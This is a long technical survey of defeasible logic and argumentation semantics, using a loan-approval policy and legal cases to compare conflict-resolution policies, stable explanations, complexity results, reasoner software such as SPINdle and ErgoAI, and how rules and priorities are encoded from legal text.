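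That is the propagating answer. Lam and colleagues report that, in general, grounded semantics corresponds to the propagating logic without team defeat, δ\*. This is because a defeated argument such as A2 can still keep another argument from being accepted, unless an accepted argument defeats it. *Argumentation semantics for defeasible logic*, by Governatori, Maher and colleagues, gives argument-based accounts of both a blocking and a propagating defeasible logic, so an argument-based approach does not require propagation.

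*An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* (Prakken, 2010) presents ASPIC+, a general framework whose users choose the language, the ranking of arguments and one of Dung's semantics. They can also include premises that are open to attack, unlike the facts in defeasible logic. Under grounded semantics, ASPIC+ has no team defeat, so it does not justify the crusader's order to kill. Under preferred semantics, which selects the largest sets of arguments that can defend themselves, the trial has two outcomes. One contains A1 and A2 and supports a guilty verdict, and the other contains B and C and supports the opposite.

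Defeasible logic programming (DeLP), which García and Simari presented in *Defeasible Logic Programming* (2004), tests one argument at a time by building a tree. The argument is the root, its defeaters are directly below it, their defeaters are below them, and so on. An argument at the end of a branch counts as undefeated. Any other argument is defeated if at least one of the arguments directly below it is undefeated. *Dynamics of Knowledge in DeLP through Argument Theory Change* (2011) illustrates two limits on the branches. No argument may appear twice on the same branch, and a defeater that is unranked against its target may not answer another such defeater.

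Under these rules, C survives in the trial. A2 defeats C by priority, and B defeats A2 without one. A1 may not answer B, because both would be unranked defeaters. So B stands, A2 falls, and DeLP concludes ¬*guilty*, as the blocking logic does. Removing the priority k3 > k4 changes DeLP's conclusion, even though *responsible* is never established. A2 becomes an unranked defeater of C, so B may no longer answer it. A2 then stands, and DeLP draws no conclusion about guilt, while the standard defeasible logic still concludes ¬*guilty*.

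DeLP also does not accept B when B itself is tested, because A1 defeats it. So B can reinstate C without being accepted, which is not possible under grounded semantics.

### When the choice does not matter

Maher (2015), in *Relating Concrete Argumentation Formalisms and Abstract Argumentation*, identified a small class of theories on which a wide range of these systems agree. In this class, each statement has at most one rule for it and one against it, and the rule for it has priority, so there are no ties to block or propagate and no teams of rules.

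The four defeasible logics also agree whenever a theory has no circular rules and ranks every pair of opposing rules. In any conflict, one applicable rule then outranks all its applicable opponents, so it wins without help from other rules on its side, and no conflict stays open. Ranking every pair is a lot of work in a large policy, and a lender may have good reason to leave some conflicts open. The choice of logic might decide the outcome wherever a pair is left unranked.

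The name "defeasible logic" does not tell a reader which policy a program uses. Maher observed in 2024 that the family was defined only by a few examples and a general idea of efficient reasoning, and that a recent member had introduced new kinds of proof condition. A trace for the applicant with the disputed default should therefore name its variant. Under the blocking policy, it should also say that r2 was "discarded because the evidence of a default is contested, not because there is none".

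## Which explanations survive new facts?

Even a trace that names its variant of the logic holds only for the facts in the file it came from. Adding a recent default to that file is enough to overturn a loan approval based on a stable income and low debt. Someone who is relying on such an approval and about to sign a contract for a house will want to know whether a new document could reverse it.

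Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2022), in *Inference to the Stable Explanations*, call an explanation stable if it supports its conclusion whatever evidence turns up later. They treat the search for one as a restricted form of abduction, reasoning backwards from a conclusion to assumptions that would explain it. For the lender, this means starting from *approve* and looking for facts that would guarantee it.

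### Which facts may be assumed

Without a restriction, the search can return the useless answer of assuming *approve*. Two papers titled *Stable Normative Explanations* extend the idea to legal norms, and both exclude this answer. The 2022 paper allows a literal as a fact only if no rule concludes it or its opposite. In the lending policy, that leaves *stable_income*, *low_debt*, *recent_default*, *guarantor*, *unverified_documents*, *under_18* and their negations.

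A consistent set of admissible facts explains q if, together with the rules and priorities, it proves +∂q. The explanation is stable if +∂q remains provable whenever more admissible facts are added and the set stays consistent. The 2022 definition requires the larger set to be consistent but does not require the added facts to be admissible. Read literally, it would let someone add ¬*approve* as a fact, so no explanation of *approve* could be stable. The 2023 *Stable Normative Explanations* fixes this by drawing the added facts from the same pool as the original ones.

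Each of these four sets of facts explains approval:

| Facts | Stable? | Facts that would end the approval |
|---|---|---|
| *stable_income*, *low_debt* | no | *recent_default*, *unverified_documents*, *under_18* |
| *stable_income*, *guarantor* | no | *unverified_documents*, *under_18* |
| *stable_income*, *guarantor*, ¬*unverified_documents*, ¬*under_18* | yes | none |
| *stable_income*, *low_debt*, ¬*recent_default*, ¬*unverified_documents*, ¬*under_18* | yes | none |

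Every stable explanation of approval contains one of the last two sets. The set with the guarantor includes no fact about defaults because r3 outranks r2, so a default would not change the conclusion. A lender who already has a guarantor can therefore skip the credit check.

A proof of approval requires only that *under_18* be absent from the file, but a stable approval requires the file to contain the negative fact ¬*under_18*, so someone must have checked the applicant's age.

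A refusal is also stable if the file contains *under_18*, or both *recent_default* and ¬*guarantor*. The refusal is not stable for the applicant with a stable income, low debt and a recent default, because a guarantor would reverse it. The 2022 paper defines stability for negative results too. If the file contains *unverified_documents*, −∂*approve* holds whatever facts are added, even though nothing yet supports a refusal.

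A stable explanation is guaranteed to hold only when facts are added. If the guarantor withdraws, a fact leaves the file, and a stable explanation that relied on it no longer holds. If the lender verifies the documents and deletes *unverified_documents*, explanations that relied on that fact also stop holding, this time in the applicant's favour.

The restriction on facts can also get in the way. Suppose the policy includes r4, the rule of thumb that holders of student accounts are under 18. A rule now concludes *under_18*, so neither *under_18* nor ¬*under_18* is admissible, and a lender holding the applicant's birth certificate has no way to enter what it shows. The remedy is another fact and a strict rule:

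```
s2:  adult_birth_certificate  →  ¬under_18
```

No rule concludes *adult_birth_certificate*, so it may be assumed, and it makes ¬*under_18* certain whatever the student account suggests.

### A stable reason or a stable conclusion

Adding admissible facts to a stable explanation of approval keeps it stable as long as the combined set is consistent, so a lender could present the entire file as an explanation. The 2023 paper guards against such padding by requiring explanations to be minimal. Its explanations are sets of arguments, the trees of rules described earlier, and each set must contain just enough arguments to make the argument for the conclusion acceptable.

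The 2023 paper also defines stability more strictly. It requires the same explanation to survive new facts, while the 2022 paper requires only that the conclusion survive. For example, a program might use r1 to explain why it approved an applicant with a stable income, low debt and a guarantor. If a default is then added to the facts, r2 defeats the argument built on r1, and the approval holds only because of r3. This makes no difference to an applicant who only wants the money, but one who was told "we approved you because of your low debt" has been given a reason that no longer holds.

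When the file rules out every attack, the smallest set of arguments contains only the income, the guarantor and r3. This explanation omits the checks on the documents and the age, although the approval is stable because of them. A program that reports conclusions as stable should print these checks anyway.

### Obligations and permissions

The 2022 paper uses defeasible deontic logic, in which O marks an obligation and P a permission. Its main example concerns who may lend at all, simplified here by one rule:

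```
p1:                                          ⇒O  ¬lend ⊗ pay_penalty
p2:  licence                                 ⇒P  lend
p3:  acts_for_principal, principal_licensed  ⇒P  lend
p4:  O banned                                ⇒O  ¬lend
p5:  insolvent                               ⇒O  banned
p6:  O repay, ¬repay                         ⇒   insolvent

p2 > p1
p3 > p1
p4 > p3
```

Rule p1 forbids lending, and the sign ⊗ means that whoever violates the ban must pay a penalty. Facts may now be obligations or permissions, such as O*repay*, the obligation to repay, which can come from a contract or another country's law. The fact *lend* explains the obligation to pay the penalty, but this explanation is not stable, because a licence would remove the obligation.

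An employee who lends on behalf of a licensed principal has permission under p3. This explanation isn't stable either, because if the employee must repay a debt and does not, p6, p5 and p4 lead to a ban that outranks p3. But new obligations and permissions alone could never overturn the explanation, since p6 also needs the plain fact ¬*repay*. The paper calls such an explanation deontically stable. This is the useful notion when the parties agree on what happened and dispute only which norms apply.

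The paper lists the licence as a stable explanation of the permission to lend, but its printed priorities do not support that. Nothing ranks p2 above p4, so for an insolvent licence holder the two rules block each other and the permission no longer follows. In the 2023 paper's version, the ban outranks the licence, so the licence is an unstable explanation. Stability is evidently hard to judge by eye, even in an example with seven rules.

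A permission may have several stable explanations, and the 2022 paper selects the one that complies with the most obligations. The inequality in its formal definition is reversed, which must be a mistake. A business would use this method to find a secure way to obtain a permission while breaking as few other rules as possible.

### What a guarantee costs

Stability is easy to check for the lending policy because all conditions are plain facts. The check only has to go through the rules against approval one at a time, adding each rule's conditions to the file if they are consistent with it, and recomputing. This takes at most three runs.

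It is hard to check whether an explanation survives new facts when the conditions of some rules are themselves conclusions of other rules. A fact that activates one opposing rule may then disable another, so testing rules one at a time is not enough. The obvious method is to try every combination of facts, but with twenty unsettled statements, each of which may turn out true, turn out false or stay unknown, there are about 3.5 billion combinations to test.

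The 2022 paper proves that deciding whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, however hard that evidence is to find. Here, the evidence that an explanation is unstable is a set of later facts that overturns it, which Maher's linear-time algorithm can check. No comparably short evidence is known for the answer "stable". "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any co-NP-complete problem. The problem remains co-NP-complete when theories include obligations and permissions, because such theories can be translated into ordinary ones in polynomial time.

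The 2022 paper concludes from this that a system which questions a user until the legal outcome is settled is not feasible in general without additional heuristics. Such a system would be useful to the Netherlands Police. People who report online trade fraud describe what happened, and a program applies defeasible rules to their account. One rule is that someone who paid, waited long enough, received nothing and did not buy from a trusted web shop is usually a victim of fraud. If a complaint doesn't mention payment, the program asks about it. If the person never paid, no further answer could turn the case into fraud, so the questions can stop.

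*Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) studies the two decisions this program has to make, when to stop asking and what to ask. The program can stop once the result is stable. Until then, it should ask for relevant answers, which are those that belong to some minimal set of additions that would make the result stable. For the applicant with a stable income and low debt, four answers are relevant to a stable approval: ¬*recent_default*, *guarantor*, ¬*unverified_documents* and ¬*under_18*. The framework also avoids the problem with the birth certificate, because its designer declares which literals a user may supply, and these can include the conclusions of rules.

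Computing the current status of a claim takes polynomial time in their setting, and stability is again co-NP-complete. Relevance is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Deciding it means checking whether there is a set of additions such that the result holds for all later additions, so even a correct guess at the set leaves a co-NP problem to solve. Nevertheless, Odekerken and colleagues wrote exact algorithms for both problems using answer set programming, and these ran fast enough on real police data for use during a conversation. An earlier approximate method never declared an unstable result stable, but it could miss stable results and so lead to needless questions. The 2022 paper is right about the worst case but too pessimistic as advice to people building these systems.

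### Auditing a credit rule list

Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, asks the same question about classifiers, programs that sort cases into "yes" and "no". A record is the set of facts disclosed so far, and an empty record gets "no". Li compiles the classifier into two lists. An entry is a set of facts at which the answer turns to "yes", and an exit is a set at which it turns back to "no". The lending example used in the paper is almost the policy above:

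```
entry k1:  {stable_income, low_debt}
exit  d1:  {stable_income, low_debt, recent_default}
entry k2:  {stable_income, low_debt, recent_default, guarantor}
```

A record t gets "yes" if it contains some entry k and there is no exit d with k ⊆ d ⊆ t. The guarantor restores the approval because k2 is a new entry that d1 does not contain. Li calls exits "defeaters", but they are sets of facts, whereas defeaters in defeasible logic are rules written with the arrow ⇝. The priorities no longer appear separately because their effects are built into the lists of entries and exits.

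An auditor fixes the universe, meaning every fact that could still be disclosed in this case. A robust core is a subset X of the universe such that every record that contains X and stays within the universe gets the same answer. If all four facts could be disclosed, the smallest core for approval is *stable_income*, *low_debt* and *guarantor*, and approval holds whether or not the default is disclosed. If the default is outside the universe, for example because the credit search is closed, *stable_income* and *low_debt* are enough.

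How hard the audit is depends on the answer being audited:

| Answer | Is this set a robust core? | Is there a core of at most a given size? |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Approved | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Refusals are easier to check than approvals because the auditor can check each entry separately. A core guarantees a refusal if, for every entry in the universe, it includes the extra facts of some exit that cancels that entry. If the only possible facts are income, debt and a default, the default alone is a core for refusal. An approval fails only when every entry present is cancelled at once, so the auditor has to consider combinations of disclosures. In both cases, the amount of work is relative to the size of the compiled lists, which can be exponentially longer than the original rules.

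Li then audited a lending list with eight facts, adding collateral, a long credit history, a high debt-to-income ratio and a fraud flag. The list compiled into 41 entries and 54 exits. For an applicant whose approval had been restored after a default, the audit returned the stable income, the low debt and the verified guarantor as the reason. It also listed two disclosures that would overturn this reason, a high debt-to-income ratio and a fraud flag. A typical robust core on this list had two members, and the largest had four.

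Li also trained decision trees on public credit, income and medical data, reduced to between 6 and 12 yes-or-no features. The median smallest core had between 1.5 and 4 members, and none had more than 5. A simple greedy method, which keeps adding the most useful fact, found a smallest core for at least 98.3 per cent of the records with a "yes". On artificial cases built to be difficult, cores grew to half the number of facts. The results on public data are weak evidence about a bank's full policy, because the models were small enough to check exhaustively and the compiled credit model grew from 43 entries and exits at 6 features to 2,993 at 12.

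Li's model records only disclosures, so an auditor can leave the fraud flag out of the universe but cannot record that somebody checked and found no fraud. Stable explanations can include that finding as a negative fact, which is the more natural way to secure an approval for an applicant with a clean record.

### Who needs the guarantee

Someone contesting a refusal mostly needs the trace, with its rules, facts and priorities, because the dispute is about what the lender did with the file it had. The stability guarantee matters to people who will act on the answer while facts are still coming in. The 2022 paper gives an example from Australia's law on spent convictions. After a certain time, a person may normally withhold an old conviction, but not from certain bodies that vet people for work with children. An applicant for such a job who asks "may I leave this out?" could get a "yes" with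 a perfect trace because nobody had entered what the job was. A stable "yes" would have required establishing that first.

Litigants are in a similar position, since the other side is looking for a fact that would overturn their case. Businesses are too when they check in advance whether they comply with a licensing law.

When a full guarantee takes too much computation, a program can print the disclosures that would defeat the reason it gives, as the credit audit did. On compiled lists, this takes one pass over the exits and some pruning. An applicant who reads "approved on your income and your guarantor; unverified documents would suspend this" knows to bring the documents for verification before signing for the house.

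## Which programs reason this way, and what do they show the user?

A lender's software needs a reasoner to warn an applicant about unverified documents. A reasoner is a program that takes facts, rules and priorities and works out what follows from them. Bryant and Krause examined fifteen such systems in *A review of current defeasible reasoning implementations* (2008), and others have appeared since. Several print only a list of conclusions, while some also give reasons, in varying detail.

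### Forward from the facts or backward from the question

A forward reasoner starts from the facts and applies rules until nothing new follows. Given a file with a stable income, low debt and a recent default, it settles every literal in the policy, including *guarantor* and *under_18*, even if no one asked about them. A backward reasoner starts from a question. For the question *approve*, it finds r1 and r3, checks their conditions, and then checks the rules against approval, which are s1, r2 and d1. If the policy also had two hundred rules about insurance, the backward reasoner would never check them.

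Bryant and Krause call forward reasoners total algorithms and backward reasoners query-based algorithms, and say the choice depends on the task. A compliance officer who wants every obligation that currently applies needs a forward reasoner, while a loan officer with one application needs only one answer. The strategy also affects explanations, as DR-DEVICE and the XSB system showed, because a reasoner that works backwards leaves a record of its failed attempts.

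Circular rules can make a backward reasoner run forever. When the lender's two branches copy each other's warnings, the question about *flagged_north* leads to *flagged_south* and back again, and an ordinary Prolog program never stops. XSB avoids this by tabling, which means storing each question with its answers and consulting the table when the same question comes up again. Kifer and Swift (2026), in *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System*, explain that once XSB has tried everything for a group of questions that depend only on one another and found no answer to any of them, it counts them all as false. Neither branch has then flagged the applicant, so rule c3 fails and the loan goes through. The standard logic gives no answer in this case.

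### SPINdle and its descendants

According to Maher's *Defeasible Reasoning via Datalog¬* (2021), the first implementation of a defeasible logic was d-Prolog. It was a Prolog program that read defeasible rules as data. Around 2000, researchers built Deimos, which answers single queries, and Delores, which computes all conclusions by Maher's linear method.

SPINdle, a forward reasoner written in Java, became the standard tool. Lam and Governatori (2009) report in *The making of SPINdle* that it handles theories with over a million rules. It supports strict rules, defeasible rules, defeaters, priorities and modal operators, which can express obligations and permissions. Its output is the extension, written as a list in which D stands for Δ and d for ∂. For the refused applicant, the list would include `+d -approve` and `-d approve`, but would not name r2 or the priority. The feature list on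 SourceForge includes a theory editor and XML export of conclusions, but no display of proofs.

Two newer versions add the reasons. One is in the programming language Racket and, according to Racket's *Overview*, explains why conclusions hold or fail and lets users try out temporary assumptions. The other, Spindle-Rust, has a manual with sample output. In that format, the explanation of the refusal would look like this:

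```
Explanation for -approve:
  -approve ← [defeasible] r2: recent_default -> -approve
    recent_default ← [fact]
  Blocked alternatives:
    r1: stable_income, low_debt -> approve
        (defeated by r2 via superiority)
  Conflict resolutions:
    r2 > r1 (superiority)
```

This is a good short trace because it shows the opposing rule that applied and the priority that overrode it. It leaves out r3, which did not apply because there was no guarantor, but the separate `why-not` command covers such rules. For each rule that could have led to approval, `why-not` reports a missing condition, a defeat by another rule, or a contradiction with something certain. The `query` command returns one of three answers (provable, refuted or unknown), so users can tell a refusal from an open case.

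The `requires` command looks for minimal sets of facts that would make a literal provable, and checks each set by running the reasoner again. In the manual's example, one of the sets that would make *flies* provable is *flies* itself. The definition of a stable explanation excludes answers like this. Without a similar restriction, the lender's software could list approval itself as what a refused applicant needs to be approved. The check also covers only the current file, so a fact added later could still overturn the result.

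The manual contradicts itself about what happens in a tie, when two applicable rules conflict and neither has priority. Its chapter on conclusions states that neither conclusion follows, but its chapter on algorithms states that both can. Under the second description, a lender who forgot to rank r1 and r2 could find the same applicant both approved and refused, which the standard logic never allows. Anyone adopting the program should test how it handles a tie before relying on its explanations.

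### Houdini

Pasetto and colleagues wrote their proof-extraction method for Houdini, a forward reasoner that runs as a web application. Users type facts, rules and priorities into a form, and the page returns the extension. Houdini numbers the rules in order of entry, so a lender's own labels would not appear in a trace. Version 1.0 handles only rules without variables and does not support obligations. *The architecture of a reasoning system for Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) describes version 2.0, which adds obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

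*Houdini (unchained)* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) compares Houdini 1.0 with SPINdle on 500 random theories with 1,000 to 10,000 rules and 8 to 40 conditions per rule. Houdini was about twice as fast overall and typically 3 to 4.5 times as fast in the reasoning itself, but it used 1.5 to 2.5 times as much memory. With 10,000 rules of 40 conditions each, Houdini took 0.67 seconds in total on average and SPINdle took 1.17. In a second experiment, where the rules had five conditions each and the starting assumptions varied, Houdini averaged 0.088 seconds and SPINdle 0.35.

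The comparison has two weaknesses. Houdini ran on Java 11 and SPINdle on Java 8, so the newer Java version may account for some of the difference. The theories in the first experiment also reused the same 200 or so conclusions, however many rules they had. This matters because Houdini's printed algorithm rechecks all undecided literals on every pass, and in an unlucky order each pass settles only one. The time could therefore grow with the square of the length on a long chain of rules with thousands of different conclusions, although Cristani and colleagues report linear growth. Both programs are fast enough for an interactive loan decision.

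### ErgoAI and its argumentation theories

ErgoAI is an open-source system that compiles its rules into XSB and answers queries by reasoning backwards from them. It replaces Flora-2, which its developers no longer maintain. Both let rule authors choose how the program resolves conflicts. Kifer and Swift call each method an argumentation theory, and ErgoAI comes with about a dozen.

ErgoAI does this by adding one condition to every defeasible rule. In simplified notation, r1 becomes:

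```
approve  :-  stable_income, low_debt,
             not defeated(r1, approve)
```

The argumentation theory is a separate set of rules that defines *defeated*. In the default theory, an applicable opposing rule defeats r1 unless r1 outranks it, so two rules with no ranking between them defeat each other. In another theory, RefuteCLP, an applicable opposing rule defeats r1 only if it outranks r1. If r1 and r2 were unranked, RefuteCLP would produce both an approval and a refusal, and the program's author would have to write further rules to deal with the contradiction.

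Users can see the conflict policy in the program's text, where a directive switches on an argumentation theory. They can also query the theory to find out why a given rule lost. Different modules of one program can use different theories, so a legal program could apply different standards to civil and criminal questions.

ErgoAI also removes two limits of the standard logic. An author can use the predicate `\opposes` to declare that any two conclusions, such as *approve* and *refer_to_manager*, conflict, and `\cancel` to switch off a particular rule under a stated condition. The lender could cancel r1 for newcomers whose foreign debts are missing from the register, without adding a literal such as *r1_usable*.

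Recording explanations makes ErgoAI slower and increases its memory use. Kifer and Swift timed it against plain XSB on questions about which points in a large graph are connected. ErgoAI was three to four times slower, which they attribute to its tables, which are three to four times larger because they hold the structures for explanations. On a chain of 100 million points, ErgoAI took 20.1 seconds of processor time and 14 gigabytes, while XSB took 5.4 seconds and 4.5 gigabytes. A fixed slowdown of that size is modest for a program that must justify its answers. However, the published benchmarks contain no conflicting rules, so they do not measure how much recording defeats slows the program. Kifer and Swift are also redesigning the explanation mechanism, so its output may change.

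The table compares the main reasoners. A dash marks a point that their published descriptions leave open.

| Reasoner | Strategy | Treatment of conflicts | Variables | Obligations and permissions | Largest reported scale | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINdle | forward | blocking by default, propagating as an option; team defeat | yes, after expansion | yes | over 1 million rules (2009) | tagged conclusions, XML export |
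| Racket version | — | — | — | — | — | reasons why a conclusion holds or fails, what-if analysis |
| Spindle-Rust | forward | manual inconsistent on ties | yes, after expansion | yes | — | proof tree, beaten rules, reasons for failure, missing facts |
| Houdini | forward | blocking; team defeat | no | from version 2.0 | 10,000 rules (2022) | tagged conclusions; proofs by a separately published method |
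| Flora-2 | backward | author's choice | yes | — | chain of 10,000 rules (2018) | no explanation facility |
| ErgoAI | backward | author's choice | yes | — | chain of 100 million points, no conflicts (2026) | built-in explanations, now under redesign; queries about defeated rules |
| Logic for large data | forward, in parallel | its own cautious variant | yes | — | 1 billion facts (2020) | — |

"Expansion" means that the program replaces each rule containing variables with all the variable-free rules it stands for. In an example from the Spindle-Rust manual, a rule with three conditions can turn into a million rules when there are 100 facts.

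### Reasoning over very large data

The last row of the table refers to the logic that Maher and colleagues designed to avoid proofs of failure. Their program makes three passes. The first computes all certain conclusions. The second lists every conclusion that the strict and defeasible rules could yield if opposing rules and priorities were ignored, leaving out conclusions whose opposite is certain. The third settles the conflicts. It can ignore an opposing rule if one of the rule's conditions is missing from the finished list, so it doesn't have to prove that the condition is unprovable.

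The new logic is more cautious as a result. For example, one applicant's name matches a defaulter's, but the applicant's bank denies the default. If the lender ranks the bank's letter above the name match, the applicant gets the loan under both the standard logic and its propagating counterpart. In the new logic, *recent_default* remains on the list of possible conclusions because the list ignores priorities, so rule r2 still blocks r1 and the applicant gets no answer.

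A trace in this logic can show that s1 did not apply because *under_18* was not on the list. That is clear enough when no rule concludes *under_18* and the file does not mention it. When the missing condition lies at the end of a long chain of rules, the program has to search the chain afterwards to find which link failed.

Distributing the work over many machines can remove more of the trace. Maher and colleagues describe an earlier parallel method with two rounds. In the first, each machine records which rules apply, with entries such as "*approve*, supported by r1" and "¬*approve*, supported by r2". In the second, all entries about one literal and its negation go to one machine, which resolves the conflict and replaces them with a result that no longer names the rules. A developer who wants explanations has to store the original entries, which takes a lot of space with a billion facts.

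Maher (2021) shows how to run the same logic on existing software by translating a defeasible theory into Datalog with negation, a simple rule language for databases in which a condition may begin with "not". Many Datalog engines exist, for hardware ranging from graphics processors to clusters, so researchers don't have to write a new reasoner for each. Maher starts from a general program that states the logic's proof conditions, then repeatedly replaces parts of it with their definitions until the theory's own rules are built in. The resulting program grows only in proportion to the size of the theory. Few Datalog engines handle every kind of circular negation, so he also works out which theories a less complete engine can still answer correctly.

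In simplified form, the lending policy's rules about approval turn into this:

```
approve    :-  stable_income, low_debt,
               not certain_refusal, not overruled
approve    :-  stable_income, guarantor,
               not certain_refusal, not overruled
overruled  :-  possible_under_18
overruled  :-  possible_recent_default, not beaten_r2
overruled  :-  possible_unverified_documents
beaten_r2  :-  stable_income, guarantor
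```

The last line replaces the priority r3 > r2 and has the conditions of r3. The three arrows are also gone, so the defeater d1 looks just like the strict rule s1. A Datalog engine that explained an approval from these lines would report that *overruled* failed, and a reader would have to know the translation to see that a guarantor outweighed a default. But because the translation is regular, a program can turn each step back into a statement about the lender's policy if the new names keep the labels of the original rules, as *beaten_r2* does here.

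### Comparing the tools

Data engineers may not be able to tell from a reasoner's documentation how it settles conflicts. Hecham, Croitoru and Bisquert (2018), in *A First Order Logic Benchmark for Defeasible Reasoning Tool Profiling*, found that tools follow different policies that are not clearly documented. They therefore wrote small theories in which the answer to one question depends on a single policy, and ran them on five tools: SPINdle, Flora-2, a prototype of ASPIC+, an implementation of DeLP, and DEFT, which handles rules that can assert the existence of unnamed individuals.

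Flora-2 blocked ambiguity, while the ASPIC+ prototype, DeLP and DEFT propagated it. Only SPINdle offered both policies. Every tool except the ASPIC+ prototype used team defeat. The paper's discussion states that no tool combines propagation with team defeat, but its results table lists DeLP and DEFT as doing so.

Hecham and colleagues warn that passing a test does not prove that a reasoner fully supports a policy. For example, their ambiguity test contains no priorities, so it could not detect that DeLP gives the blocking answer in the criminal trial, where one rule outranks another. A lender should therefore test a reasoner on cases that use its own rules and priorities.

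The same tests measured speed. On a chain of 600 rules, SPINdle took 0.24 seconds and DEFT 0.33, while DeLP and the ASPIC+ prototype each took around 100 seconds. On a chain of 10,000 rules, SPINdle took 16 seconds, Flora-2 45 and DEFT 289, and the other two failed. Cristani and colleagues later timed SPINdle at about a second on 10,000 much longer rules, but they used a different machine, and their rules had no variables for SPINdle to expand. On a test of long disputed chains of size 1,800, SPINdle ran out of memory, while Flora-2 finished in 17 seconds. The 2009 figure of a million rules therefore may not hold for every kind of theory.

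In *Legal Representation and Reasoning in Practice*, Batsakis, Baryannis and colleagues used legal examples to compare SPINdle for defeasible logic, TOAST for ASPIC+, and DLV for answer set programming with priorities. Their first example was the criminal trial with the rules on compensation. By default, SPINdle gave the blocking answer (not guilty, compensation due), but it gave no verdict when switched to propagation. TOAST returned only the two pieces of evidence, and DLV returned nothing.

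The second example was a contract for testing a product. The licensee may not publish results without approval, and one who does must remove them within 24 hours. For a licensee who had published without approval, all three tools concluded that the licensee may still use the product, must not publish or comment, and must remove the material. But only SPINdle could represent obligations directly. In the other tools, Batsakis and colleagues had to invent literals such as `obl_not_publish`, and in TOAST they also had to declare by hand that this conflicts with `obl_publish`. A trace from SPINdle could therefore state an obligation directly, while the other tools would return an invented name that someone would have to translate.

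The third example, a set of US regulations on reporting the side effects of drugs, took 96 rules to encode. Every tool answered within about 0.3 seconds, so speed is no reason to prefer one for a regulation of this size.

They also noted that SPINdle and TOAST give no warning when the facts contradict each other. DLV returns no answer, so the user can at least see that something is wrong with the file.

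## Where do the rules and priorities come from?

These reasoners all take their rules as given. Suppose the lender's written policy counts a default as recent for two years, but the employee who turned the policy into rules used *recent_default* for any default. The program then refuses an applicant over a payment missed ten years ago, and the trace correctly lists the fact, r2 and the priority r2 > r1. Only comparing the rules with the written policy would show that the lender should have approved the loan.

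### From a clause to rules

Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code lets a phone company close a complaint only "with the consent of the Consumer or former Customer", or if the company has complied with one of three later clauses, (c), (d) and (e). Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use this provision as an example. With O for an obligation and P for a permission, a complete encoding looks like this:

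```
j1:  complaint              ⇒O  ¬close
j2:  complaint, consent     ⇒P  close
j3:  complaint, complied_c  ⇒P  close
j4:  complaint, complied_d  ⇒P  close
j5:  complaint, complied_e  ⇒P  close

j2 > j1
j3 > j1
j4 > j1
j5 > j1
```

Rule j1 comes from the word "only". The rule is easy to miss because the rest of the sentence lists what the company may do. Each "or" needs a separate rule because the comma in a rule means "and". Horner and colleagues write the rules without priorities, but then j1 and j2 block each other when the customer consents. The four priorities make consent an exception to the ban.

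An encoder might instead give j1 the conditions ¬*consent*, ¬*complied_c*, ¬*complied_d* and ¬*complied_e*. Horner and colleagues reject this kind of rule because the extra conditions are unnecessary. The conditions are also harmful because each must be proved separately. If the file doesn't mention consent, for example, the ban does not apply and the company breaks no rule by closing the complaint.

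Clause (c) has its own requirements, so the encoder must also write a rule that concludes the literal *complied_c* when the company has met them. Without that rule, j3 never applies. The trace would contain the line "j3 discarded: *complied_c* is not a fact, no rule for it", which a reader could easily take to mean that the company had ignored clause (c).

Anecdotal reports from large projects suggest that an experienced encoder manages four or five pages a day. Some of the rules are not in the text. Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-support system applied to Law*, encode European rules on police data, and add rules that cover default cases and decide which provision prevails. When two of their rules contradict each other, they suspect a wrong encoding or a missing exception, and the system refers the conflict to an expert. This catches only mistakes that cause a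 conflict, so it would miss the misread *recent_default*.

Even careful encoders can write different rules for the same law. Horner and colleagues report an experiment in which three experienced encoders independently translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. About half of their terms corresponded in meaning, but only 3 per cent of their rules did. After the three agreed on a vocabulary, 85 per cent of the terms and between 26 and 53 per cent of the rules corresponded. A reader cannot tell from a trace produced from one encoder's rules that another encoder would have written different ones.

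### Which rule prevails

An exception within a sentence tells the encoder which rule should win. Two separate laws can conflict without either mentioning the other. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, list three old legal principles for such cases:

- *Lex superior*: the norm from the higher source prevails, so federal law beats state law.
- *Lex posterior*: the later norm prevails over the earlier one.
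- *Lex specialis*: the norm for specific circumstances prevails over the general one.

Legislators can also state explicitly that one norm overrides another. In each case, the encoder writes a priority such as r > s, which does not record the reason for the ranking.

The reason for a priority matters because the principles can conflict. In an example by Governatori and colleagues, an immigrant to Italy applies to join the army under a 1992 law, and the army rejects him on the basis of the constitution. The army relies on *lex superior*, while his lawyer relies on *lex specialis* because the law expressly covers foreigners who enlist to obtain citizenship. Both sides agree on the facts and on how to read both norms, so the outcome depends entirely on which norm has priority.

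A second case shows one principle supporting opposite rankings. Italian law allowed medically assisted reproduction only in cases of sterility. A couple who both had cystic fibrosis could conceive, but wanted the treatment in order to have a healthy child. Medical practice in fifteen European countries supported their request. In simplified form:

```
facts:  embryo, genetic_disease

v1:  embryo                     ⇒  ¬sterile
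v2:  ¬sterile                   ⇒  ¬eligible
v3:  ¬sterile, genetic_disease  ⇒  eligible
v4:  ¬eligible                  ⇒  ¬treatment
```

The Italian judge ranked v2 above v3, because a statute outranks medical practice, so v4 applied and the couple lost. The European Court of Human Rights reversed the ranking. Governatori and colleagues justify the reversal by *lex specialis*, since v3 covers a narrower case, and also by *lex superior*, since they now count v3 as a European norm. The result under *lex superior* therefore depends on which source each rule is assigned to. Whoever encodes the rules can store the principle and the source beside each priority, so that the program prints "v2 > v3, because a statute outranks medical practice" and a lawyer can respond to that reason.

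### Correcting a wrong decision

Governatori and colleagues ask whether someone who cannot change the facts or the rules can still get the conclusion they want by changing the priorities. Lawyers are often in this position, and so is a lender who thinks the program was wrong to refuse the applicant with the recent default. Reversing the priority r2 > r1 is enough to get that loan approved.

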